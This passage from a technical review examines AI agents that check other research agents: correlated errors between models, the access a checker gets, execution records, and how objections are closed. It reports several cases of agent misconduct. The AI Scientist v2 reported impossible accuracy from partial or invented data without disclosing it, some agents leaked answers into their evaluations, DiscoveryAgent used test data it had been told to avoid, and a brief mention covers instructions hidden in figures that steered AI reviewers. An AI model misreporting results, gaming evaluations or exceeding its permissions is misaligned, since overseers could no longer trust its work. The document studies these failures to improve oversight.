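| Same model, same conversation | 27.1% |
| Same model, second review in the same conversation | 21.7% |
| Same model, fresh session | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% |

Only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier report on the same-model reviews, similarly found that a fresh session beat a second review in the old conversation but did not reliably beat a single review. These results provide little evidence that a fresh context alone makes a large difference.

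One fresh copy and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh copies. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. The mixed pair may have done better than two fresh copies largely because its second reviewer was better. The GPT-5.4 reviews in that pair found 64 errors, while the fresh copies were uneven, with one set of reviews finding 56 and the others 37 and 29.

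Song's data have other weaknesses. The raw outputs of the same-model reviews no longer exist. A matching program was used to identify which errors each reviewer had found, and nobody checked its results by hand. Many of the fresh copies' reviews were in English while the answer key was in Korean, which may have lowered their scores.

Lu and colleagues provide broader evidence from 37 open models and nine sets of problems. They calculated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept generating answers until a checker accepted one. The checker saw only the problem and the answer, so a model checking its own work was in effect a fresh copy. Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checkers in the same family, and most from checkers in other families. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

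Together, these results favor using a capable model from another family. They do not support replacing a strong fresh copy with a weak model from another family, since the lightweight reviewer in Song's test scored below the fresh copy and the weak one in Tanveer's changed nothing.

### Shared blind spots

A second checker is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose that two checkers each miss a share m of the errors, and that their misses have a correlation of c. The correlation is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors.

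The chance that both miss an error is the product of their separate chances, m², plus the covariance of their misses. For a yes-or-no event with probability m, the variance is m(1 − m), so the covariance is c·m(1 − m). This gives

both miss = m² + c·m(1 − m)

With m = 0.3, 9% of the errors get past both checkers at c = 0 and 19.5% at c = 0.5. At c = 1, 30% get past both, and the second checker catches nothing the first missed.

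Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general form for checkers with different miss rates:

both miss = m₁m₂ + c·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

In Song's counts, for example, the fresh copy missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been unrelated, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They missed 65 of the same errors, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

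A larger study also found substantial overlap in the errors of different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

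Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For instance, a Qwen judge rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

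*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average error correlations of 0.38 on hard questions and 0.46 on an easier mixture for 15 models current in mid-2026. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than others. At a correlation of 0.4, two checkers that each miss 30% of errors would both miss about 17% of them, nearly twice as many as independent checkers would.

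Models' forecasts may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures describe errors in estimated probabilities, so they cannot be used directly as values of c, but they are a reason for caution when one model checks whether another's result looks plausible.

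Choosing a checker from a different model family may reduce the correlation between the two models without greatly reducing the errors that both miss. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge whether fixed claims were true, and they read each verdict from the model's internal activity. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another method of reading the verdicts it was no lower.

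By the formula, two checkers that each miss 30% of errors will both miss 16.6% of them at c = 0.36 and 14.5% at c = 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but one checker improves and misses only 20%, both will miss 12.6%. Accuracy should therefore usually count for more than family in choosing a second checker. Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from using other families, possibly because their checkers judged solutions written by models, where a familiar line of reasoning can mislead, whereas Gorbett and colleagues gave every model the same claims.

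Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A builder asks both checkers about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, such as "the new training schedule raised accuracy" and "the new training schedule did not raise accuracy." A checker that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and if both checkers accept both, they share an error. The test misses shared errors when both checkers accept the false statement and reject the true one.

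### Several checkers

With several checkers, the builder also has to decide how to combine their verdicts. A majority vote gains little when the checkers make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this with a standard formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average error correlation of c, they carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)·c)

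independent judges. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39 when they judged how one sentence bears on another. They were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, while its best member achieved 71.8% alone. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

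The pattern also appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often selected a wrong one.

The average correlation between pairs of models can understate the risk that all of them fail together. Chen found that 67 models all failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while estimates based on pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1% to 2.3%. The finding rests on 17 problems, so its exact size is uncertain, but a unanimous panel is clearly weaker evidence than you would expect from its size.

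Collecting every checker's objections is more promising than voting, because only one checker has to find a real error. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Terminal-Bench by giving the coding agent the combined findings of several critics before it revised its work. They also tried repeated rounds of review and revision with one critic.

| Review | Accuracy | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
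| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

Four critics did almost as well as four rounds and cost 19% less, because the expensive coding agent had to resume work only once. The averages don't show the large differences between models. A second round raised the accuracy of Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered that of Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

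Using more checkers also produces more false alarms. If each of four checkers wrongly rejects 10% of correct work, and they do so independently, at least one will object to about 34% of it. A coding agent can often dismiss a false alarm by running the test that supposedly fails. Builders should be more cautious about adding checkers that cannot supply such a test.

### From coding and mathematics to experiments

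Both main studies used tasks whose results a program could grade as right or wrong, which favors checking. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic puzzles than in factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, whereas checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

An experiment involves both kinds of work. Comparing code with a plan resembles the programming tasks, so the gains on those tasks may carry over fairly well. Noticing that an unmentioned variable could explain a result depends more on knowledge of the field. A checker without this knowledge will miss the problem, and a producing agent without it may be unable to fix the problem, so both r and u could be lower.

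The gain formula also treats each answer as either right or wrong. The agent-written papers that Lee and colleagues examined often had several defects, and a paper with three errors still counts as wrong after an agent fixes one. For experiments, applying the formula to individual claims or results makes more sense.

False rejections also waste more time in experiments than in olympiad problems. Wrongly rejecting an olympiad solution makes the producing agent spend a little more time writing, while wrongly rejecting a training run may make it repeat days of computation, even if the result stays correct. The formula leaves out this extra work, which gives a builder another reason to prefer a checker with a low false-rejection rate.

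Checkers in an experiment may also share misleading evidence. In the run where Claude Fable 5 built its completeness check from the launcher's faulty list, a model from any other company could have read the same list and confirmed the same "41/41". Choosing a different model doesn't prevent this kind of correlated error, so the checker needs the locked plan and the execution record.

A small test by Bui and Mai comes closer to data analysis. Models answered questions about 48 forecasts of electricity demand in Singapore, such as whether the average error exceeded a certain size. Two procedures for producing the final answers disagreed on only five of the 48. Each procedure was correct on just eight, so both were wrong on at least 35 of the 43 where they agreed. Bui and Mai could detect these shared errors only by recalculating all 48 answers from the source data.

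## Deciding what the checker may see and run

Even a capable checking agent will miss an error that does not show up in the evidence it sees. The builder decides how much evidence the agent receives and whether it may run programs itself. In the table, each level of access includes the levels above it.

| Access | Errors that become visible | Errors that can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Contradictions, faulty mathematics, claims wider than the described experiment | Anything the paper omits |
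| Code | Programs that depart from the described method, leaked answers | Which runs took place, and which ones the agent discarded |
| Full execution record | Numbers from the wrong run, selective reporting, undisclosed changes | Outputs that are wrong throughout the record |
| Permission to rerun | Outputs that the code does not produce, results that depend on chance | Mistakes in the code or design that every rerun repeats |

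Giving the checking agent more access takes more computing time and gives the agent more to read. It can also expose the agent to the same arguments that misled the producing agent.

### What a paper can reveal

Some errors are visible in the text. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on astrophysics papers with 177 inserted errors and machine-learning papers with 180. The best reviewers found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed most errors even when they were blatant.

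Other errors do not appear in the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented classification task. They deliberately mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test items, so no method could be expected to score above 80%. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In several runs it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always disclose this.

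Selective reporting is even harder to see, because the paper includes only the selected experiment. Luo and colleagues tested the component of The AI Scientist v2 that picks which experiment to report, giving it five candidates at a time. When they arranged the scores so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result, the component chose that candidate in 49% of trials. It never chose the worst candidate when the test results agreed with the training and validation results.

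Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect such flaws. It was 51% accurate, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% accurate when it also had the logs and code. The logs helped it detect selective reporting and poorly chosen tests or measures, and the code helped it detect faulty implementations.

These systems date from 2025, but newer AI reviewers also benefit from seeing code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One scientist credited an AI reviewer with finding a computational bias in the code that no reviewer could have found in the manuscript.

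### A journal run by agents

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest trial of agents reviewing agents. Maier (2026) summarizes it in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a paper server and a chat workspace. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were supposed to leave the code and the papers to the agents. The agents produced 936 studies, most of them on small language models, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

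In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Its referees saw only the text. They identified the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly stated the limitation. If their objections had decided which papers were rejected, recall would have been 69% and the false-rejection rate 63%, so an objection was almost no help in telling a broken draft from a corrected one. The agent that edited the journal concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

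The editor had found a better method partly by accident. When the referees stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Maier reports that it found a serious mismatch between code and claim in each of them within 15 minutes:

- One program was supposed to verify answers but looked them up in the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
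- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Within a hundred seconds of the editor posting a warning, another agent had audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrawn the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' objections into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 objections the referees rated major, 77 (about half) overturned a paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 (a fifth) of the 120 rated minor. A builder who lets only major objections block the work would therefore miss some that overturn the conclusion. These figures do not give the share of papers with false conclusions, because they count objections rather than papers and each script is itself an analysis that can be wrong.

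Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans'. This claim was based on two Gemini models, which read the text of 202 agent papers and similar human ones and scored the agent papers about two points higher for rigor on a ten-point scale. Given how the journal's text-only referees performed, such scores are weak evidence that the experiments were sound. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results.

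### Null results

The agents were much better at reporting numbers than at interpreting them. Auditing agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. But of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% presented a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect.

Suppose the old training schedule reaches 80% accuracy and the new one 80.5%, each on a separate set of 1,000 test items. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +4 points, so the result is compatible with both a loss and the two-point gain the researcher hoped for. If the measured difference stayed the same, the agents would need about 5,500 items per schedule to rule out a two-point gain.

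An agent that only compares the paper with the output files will confirm both accuracies and the p-value but miss the mistake. It also needs the confidence interval and the smallest difference that matters. That difference should be in the locked plan. A script can then allow the claim "no gain of two points or more" only if the whole interval lies below two points.

Agents can also misread a technical fault as a finding. Maier describes agents that plotted thousands of errors from a service that was refusing their requests and presented the plot as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A checking agent with access to the raw log would have seen the error messages behind the plot's falling line.

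### The same auditor with and without the record

In *DiscoveryAgent*, researchers at Stanford and other institutions describe a system of the same name that carries out long computational studies and saves its state after every step. Separate audit agents can then search this record, and the researchers measured its value.

For the test, DiscoveryAgent and two other systems had each built a program to classify stars whose brightness varies. The researchers took 50 claims from each system's report and corrupted 25 of them, repeating this with five different selections. The corruptions changed numbers or sample sizes, exaggerated effects, removed caveats or described validations that had never taken place. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection.

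The score was F1, which Song also used. With precision P and recall R, the formula is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1. For example, an auditor that flags 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and one correct claim has precision and recall of 0.96, so its F1 is also 0.96.

The auditor's average F1 was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record and 0.268 with the report alone. The lower score means it caught only four or five of the 25 corrupted claims, unless most of its flags were false alarms. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67 but would have been useless as a check.

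The auditor also did worse with the records of the other two systems, although these generally contained the evidence. The errors it missed suggest why:

- One report had inflated the coverage of a color band from 44.3% to 58.7%. The summary of the dataset did not give the true value and only pointed to another file. Three of six audits caught the error.
- Another claim had reduced the rate of confusion between two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. The correct figure was in the output of a notebook (a file that mixes code and results) but not in the main results table. Five of nine audits caught it.
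- A report had dropped a warning that the same validation data had served both to choose the model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across separate experiments, and all three audits missed it.
- Several summaries mixed scores from different versions of a model. Two of nine audits missed inflated scores for rare types as a result.

The three systems had made different claims, and some corruptions were harder to spot than others, but DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for that difficulty. A cleaner test would be to reorganize one system's record and give the same auditor both the original and the reorganized version.

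### Eight human reviewers

The researchers also tested whether the auditor helps people. Eight machine-learning researchers had an hour each to review a paper with 36 seeded errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the saved record and an audit agent to question.

| | Paper and code | With record and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported, all four people | 21 | 33 |
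| Findings that matched a seeded error | 1 | 14 |
| Different seeded errors found, per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The difference is large, but *DiscoveryAgent* barred the first group from using any AI tools, so the comparison mixes the benefit of the record with the benefit of having an AI search it. A third group with an ordinary coding agent and no record would have separated the two. Even the people with the audit agent found only about a tenth of the seeded errors in their hour. Some findings that matched no seeded error may still have been correct, since a paper written by an agent may well contain errors that nobody planted.

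The auditor was also useful outside these tests. While DiscoveryAgent was developing a program to predict the effects of protein mutations, it downloaded test data that it had been told to avoid. An audit agent traced some stored predictions back to the download and identified the round in which it had happened. The researchers restored the state from the end of the fifth round, blocked the source and resumed. With only the final program, they would have had to start again or guess how far the leak had spread.

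### When the record itself is wrong

The auditor could detect the corrupted claims because the correct version was still in the record. The F1 of 0.965 therefore measures whether an auditor notices that a report disagrees with its record, not whether the record is scientifically correct, and the researchers state this limit. If a faulty program had produced the original number, the auditor would have found that number in the record and approved it.

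Dong (2026) tested both situations in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*. Dong started with 74 correct programs for scientific calculations and put each in a small package with a log, a results file and a report that linked each number to its source. Dong also made a faulty version of each package. In 49 of these, the report, the results file and the log disagreed. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same wrong value into all three, either a thousand times too large or off by 5%.

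A script that traced numbers to their sources flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 consistent ones. A model from a different company than the model that wrote the programs flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. Its explanation was sound for 21 of the 23. It also flagged 12 of the 74 packages that were supposed to be correct, but eight of those 12 had defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

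This supports giving the checking agent the code even when a script has already matched every number to a file. But these were short programs that output one or a few numbers, and no agent can work out from reading code what a network will score after days of training.

### Letting the checker run programs

Some errors are hard to find by reading, even in small files. In another of Dong's tests, the model looked for faults in data tables of 120 rows. It was good at noticing implausible values, such as an average atomic radius that did not fit the atoms listed. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which the values to be predicted had been shuffled. Finding duplicates takes one line of code, so a checking agent should at least be allowed to run its own calculations on the data.

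Rerunning the producing agent's program also exposes a wrong value that appears in both the log and the report, because the program will return a different one. Like the repeated runs in Curie, rerunning cannot expose a mistake in the program itself.

The plan should set a tolerance for the comparison after the rerun that suits the size of each result. Dong's script missed four faults because it used a standard function that, by default, ignores differences below about one hundred-millionth. This is harmless for an accuracy of 80%, but if the correct answer is 0.000000000002, the function treats a value a thousand times larger as equal.

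An agent that reruns the work should not see the number it is supposed to reproduce. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) cites a test in which agents tried to reproduce results in social science. Giving them the paper slightly improved their accuracy, but when materials were missing, they sometimes returned the published number as their own result. The harness can prevent this by withholding the reported values and comparing them with the agent's output afterwards. It should also require the log of the run that produced the output.

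A failed reproduction does not prove the original wrong either. The same paper describes organizers who withdrew an accusation against a published result after discovering that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. A checking agent should therefore have to show where its run first differs from the original before its objection can block the work.

Full reruns often take too much compute. In some audits, agents only reviewed the training logs. A compromise is to repeat the final steps that need little compute, such as scoring a saved network on the test set, and to retrain with one or two seeds chosen by the harness. The saved network must come with its training log, because otherwise the agent can only confirm the score of a network of unknown origin.

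*DiscoveryAgent* splits these permissions between two kinds of auditor. The read-only auditor can search the record but cannot change anything or rerun the research. The other can run code, but the original files are locked and its output goes into a separate folder. Locking the files and separating the output is a sensible default for any checker that runs programs, because an auditor that can edit the record could destroy evidence or "fix" the result it is supposed to test.

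The checker should also have no internet access or passwords unless the check requires them. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) mentions cases in which instructions hidden in published figures could steer AI reviewers. Files from a producing agent can contain similar text, even by accident, and a checker with few permissions can do less harm if it follows such instructions.

### What to keep from the checker

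A producing agent usually leaves a long explanation of why its work is correct. This explanation can anchor the checker, which means the checker gives too much weight to what it reads first. *Cross-Context Review* adds a practical reason to leave the explanation out. Models tend to perform worse as their input grows, and a working session often exceeds 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the finished work may be only 5,000.

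*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) measured how far such influence travels. One agent read ten slanted comments before taking a position on a case, then passed its reasoning to the next agent in a chain. The comments moved the first agent's position by 0.171 on the study's scale. About half of this shift remained two agents later, although the later agents never saw the comments. When each agent passed on its position and confidence but not its reasoning, this remaining shift fell from 0.097 to 0.021.

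Filtering out suspicious arguments would not have achieved this, because only 4.9% of the first agent's explanations repeated a claim from the comments, and the rest still showed a shift of 0.147. The agents were taking positions, not reviewing experiments, so the size of the effect may be different when they do. Still, the result is a good reason to pass files between agents instead of persuasive summaries.

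Knowing an experiment's main result can also mislead a checker. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), reasoning models graded solutions that reached the correct answer through a flawed argument. The models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked the flaw or invented a justification for it. Similarly, a checker that knows a new training schedule raised the score by two points, as everyone expected, may read the code less critically. To avoid this, the checker can review the code before the harness reveals the result.

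*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a physics laboratory that controls information in this way. The agent that judged whether an experiment was feasible received the manuscript and the full specification of the apparatus, but not the lead agent's earlier conversations. Agents proposing experiments did not see one another's proposals. But the raw measurements stayed on the instrument's computer, and the agents that assessed them received only written laboratory reports. Those reports could have hidden the same kinds of error as the optimistic summaries did in Trehan and Chopra's system.

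Withholding information from the checker has two drawbacks. First, the evidence it needs is sometimes in the producing agent's reasoning. For instance, only Claude Fable 5's transcript revealed why it was repeating its training runs. Second, a checker that does not know exactly what the agent was supposed to deliver will object to the wrong things. When Dong gave a model one step of a scientific program but described the whole problem as the task, the model flagged 68.7% of the correct programs at least once in eight readings. Some of its objections were that the step did not solve the whole problem. When Dong reworded the task to describe the step, the share of correct programs flagged fell to 36.0%, but recall also fell, from 87.7% to 72.8%.

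A builder can get most of both benefits by having the checker work in two passes. In the first pass, the checker receives the locked plan, a precise description of the deliverable, the code, the data and the raw outputs, and writes its objections. The harness then releases the transcript and the producing agent's explanation. The checker may add or withdraw objections, but it must cite a file for each withdrawal. This arrangement combines findings from separate studies and has yet to be tested directly. The first pass may have a limited effect, because the previous section gave evidence that a fresh context alone changes little.

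### What a usable record contains

The execution record has to support all of these checks, including those that nobody thought of when the experiment began.

| Entry | What it lets a checker establish |
|---|---|
| Every version of the plan, with dates | Whether the hypothesis or analysis changed after results arrived |
| The exact code behind each run | Whether the program implements the plan |
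| The data, its source and its division into training and test sets | Whether test data leaked or the agent substituted other data |
| Seeds, settings and software versions | Whether a rerun gives the same result |
| Raw output of every run, including failed and discarded ones | Whether the agent reported only the best run |
| A link from each reported number to its run and calculation | Whether the number belongs to the claim |
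| Decisions by agents and people, with reasons | Who changed course, and what they knew at the time |

The harness should write these entries as the work proceeds. If the producing agent assembles the record afterwards, it may leave out runs it considers unimportant, which are often the ones a checker needs.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, the software saves a checkpoint after every request to a specialized agent. Each checkpoint holds the agents' conversations, the intermediate results, the draft report and the settings, along with a human-readable version. The code and figures are stored in Git, which keeps every earlier version of a file, and each saved version is labeled with the number of the round and request that produced it. A checker can therefore match an agent's conversation at a given moment with the code and figures that existed then.

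The errors that auditors missed in the other systems' records suggest three more rules. Each result should have one authoritative entry containing the value itself, so that a checker doesn't have to follow references from file to file. If a table includes scores from different versions of a model, each score should be labeled with its version. Any warning about a result should be in the same entry as the result.

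Few published systems provide this much. *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey of 24 systems that can run research tasks, found that the code is public for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces that a checker needs to reproduce a run are public for only 38%. Some of the other developers may keep such records privately, where only their own checking agents can use them. For most of these systems, an outside auditor can get no further than the second row of the table of access levels.

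A record must also remain trustworthy after the experiment ends, when other agents build on it. In *Symposium*, Pratt (2026) proposes a permanent history for a community of research agents, in which nobody can alter a published entry. An agent corrects a mistake by publishing a new entry that names the one it replaces and gives the reason. The old entry stays readable, so a checker can reconstruct what a later experiment relied on when it ran.

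Citations in Symposium can point to a single cell of a table. An agent must declare which parts of an entry other agents may cite as evidence. If an agent writes in its introduction that new training schedules usually help, another agent could mention this remark but could not use it to support a claim. It could, however, cite the measured accuracy of a particular run. Every claim must also state its scope, which addresses the overreach that ScientistCrew's auditors found difficult to catch.

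Software can confirm that an agent has filled in the scope, but not that the scope is right. Pratt leaves such judgments to the community's members. He illustrates the design with invented entries, so its effect on real research is still unknown. Permanence also creates a risk, because evidence in a replaced entry remains valid to cite. Agents readily follow outdated files, as the coding agents in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* did. A harness with a permanent history should therefore show the newest version by default and warn any agent that cites an older one.

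## Turning objections into corrections

Agents often notice an error and leave it in place, as many did in the runs that Lee and colleagues examined. A separate checking agent does not solve this if the producing agent can ignore its findings. The harness therefore has to track every objection until someone other than the producing agent closes it.

### From objection to closed issue

The harness can store each objection as an issue with a status, much as Curie stores the state of a partition. The procedure below combines practices from several systems.

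| Step | Who acts | What the harness requires |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Checking agent | The file at fault, the claim it affects, and what would settle the matter |
| Answer | Producing agent | A change to the work, or evidence that the objection is wrong |
| Rerun | Harness | New results from the changed step and every step that depends on it |
| Close | Checking agent or a third agent | A reading of the new evidence, with the reason for closing |

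Suppose a checking agent finds in the configuration files that the runs with the new training schedule had 12,000 steps and those with the old one only 10,000. The objection affects the main claim, a two-point gain. The producing agent has to run the old schedule for 12,000 steps too, because a sentence under "limitations" would leave the claim resting on an unfair comparison. Meanwhile, the harness marks everything that depends on the old baseline as out of date, including the average, the significance test and the sentence in the abstract. The checking agent closes the issue after reading the new logs.

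The producing agent may also be right. If no run used the configuration file, the producing agent can point to training logs that show 12,000 steps on both sides, and the checking agent can close the issue without a rerun.

Corrections can get lost on the way to the final paper. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a chain of agents in which software checked the numbers after every handoff and passed on the right value when it found a wrong one. In 87 of the 266 errors it caught, the software removed the wrong number but the next agent did not include the right one. The checking agent should therefore check that the finished text contains the corrected value and no longer contains the old one.

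### A verdict that forces a response

*AutoResearch* (2026), published in August by EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, describes a system in which a checking agent's verdict determines what may happen next. The checking agent starts with a fresh context and receives the hypothesis, the plan, the experimental files and the criteria, but not the producing agent's reasoning. It returns a verdict of pass, partial or fail. If the verdict is partial or fail, the system has to diagnose the problem, revise the work or rerun the experiment, so a result that only partially passes can't go into the paper as it is.

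One test required multiplying two large matrices in under 200 milliseconds, with a small numerical error and times that varied by less than 20% over ten trials. The first attempt was fast and accurate, but its times varied too much. The system found that this was because the program had measured processor time, which adds up the work of several cores, instead of elapsed time. After the correction and a rerun, the multiplication took a stable 3.4 milliseconds.

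This is a good example of a correction, but the failed criterion was a number in the plan that a script could have checked. It is therefore better evidence for setting criteria in advance than for using a fresh context. The developers also audited the records of their own system and four others. On this task, they confirmed 4 issues in their own system's records and 5 to 8 in each of the others. On a second task, image search, they confirmed 5 in their own and 11 to 27 in each of the others. The audit was not independent, and the developers report no ablation of the forced response, so its contribution remains unknown.

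The system can also end a project with its hypothesis supported, refuted or undecided, so the agents don't have to keep revising until a result looks positive.

### Critical reviews that changed little

The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* received plenty of criticism, but no rule required them to resolve it. Each had six days to answer the central question of a paper that was not yet public. A subagent that saw only the finished document reviewed the drafts, as did three outside AI reviewing tools. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale, giving one a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

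The subagent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. But the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

The harsher reviews contained many of the experts' main criticisms, such as the use of hand-picked data, but mixed them with many minor points, and the agents treated all of them as similarly important. Grading each objection by severity, as the physics reviewers in JFC do, would address this failure. It would not have been enough, because resolving a fundamental objection often meant starting again. Neither agent did so, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

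Kirgis and colleagues caution that the reviews may not have been discerning. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) gives reason for this concern. It tested several ways of using language models to review submissions to a machine-learning conference. At a realistic acceptance rate, only one method was more accurate than rejecting every paper, by 0.3 percentage points, and only under one of two definitions of a correct decision. That baseline is hard to beat, since rejecting everything is right 70% of the time if a conference accepts 30% of papers. Even so, rejections alone are weak evidence of discernment in a reviewer that has never accepted a paper.

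The agents handled factual errors much better. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five.

### Wrong revisions

An agent that takes an objection seriously can still make the wrong change. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured how often this happens when language models revise answers to mathematics and science questions. In some tests, three agents debated for five rounds, and in others a single model reviewed its own answer. Across 14 combinations of model, question set and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

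The study counted every changed answer as a "detection", whatever had prompted the change, so later work is wrong to cite these figures as describing revisions after a reviewer's objection. The study also used older models and turned off the Gemini model's reasoning. Tanveer's experiment used actual reviewers, and its counts fall within or just below the same range. When the producing agent changed its answer after a rejection, the new answer was wrong 74% of the time with the same-model reviewer and 50% with the reviewer from another model family.

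A high share of wrong revisions need not lower accuracy, because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change the score on a mathematics test. In the debates, GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points on competition problems even though 84% of its changed answers were wrong. Accuracy falls when correct answers are changed to wrong ones. Nilayam and colleagues put these changes at under 2% of the total, but their other figures contradict this. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, about 43 of its 126 changes produced the right answer. Its accuracy still fell by two points, so many of the other changes must have replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

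A wrong revision to an experiment wastes a rerun even if it does no other harm. The checking agent can reduce this waste by stating the conditions the corrected work must meet, for example that both schedules train for the same number of steps. A script can then test the revision against those conditions before the harness allocates compute for the rerun.

### Correct objections that nobody used

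The opposite failure is a correct objection that changes nothing. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two arrangements of gpt-oss-120b agents on 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems. In the pipeline, a planner, a solver and a reviewer had separate jobs, and the reviewer sent its critique to the solver. In the open discussion, three agents worked on one shared answer, which all three had to approve before submission.

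| | Pipeline with a reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the warnings | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repairs guided by a critique | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Tokens per problem | 400,000 | 616,000 |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but its solver ignored most of the useful critiques. The two arrangements also differ in other ways, such as who approves the answer and how much text the agents produce, so the comparison can't show that ignored critiques caused the gap in accuracy.

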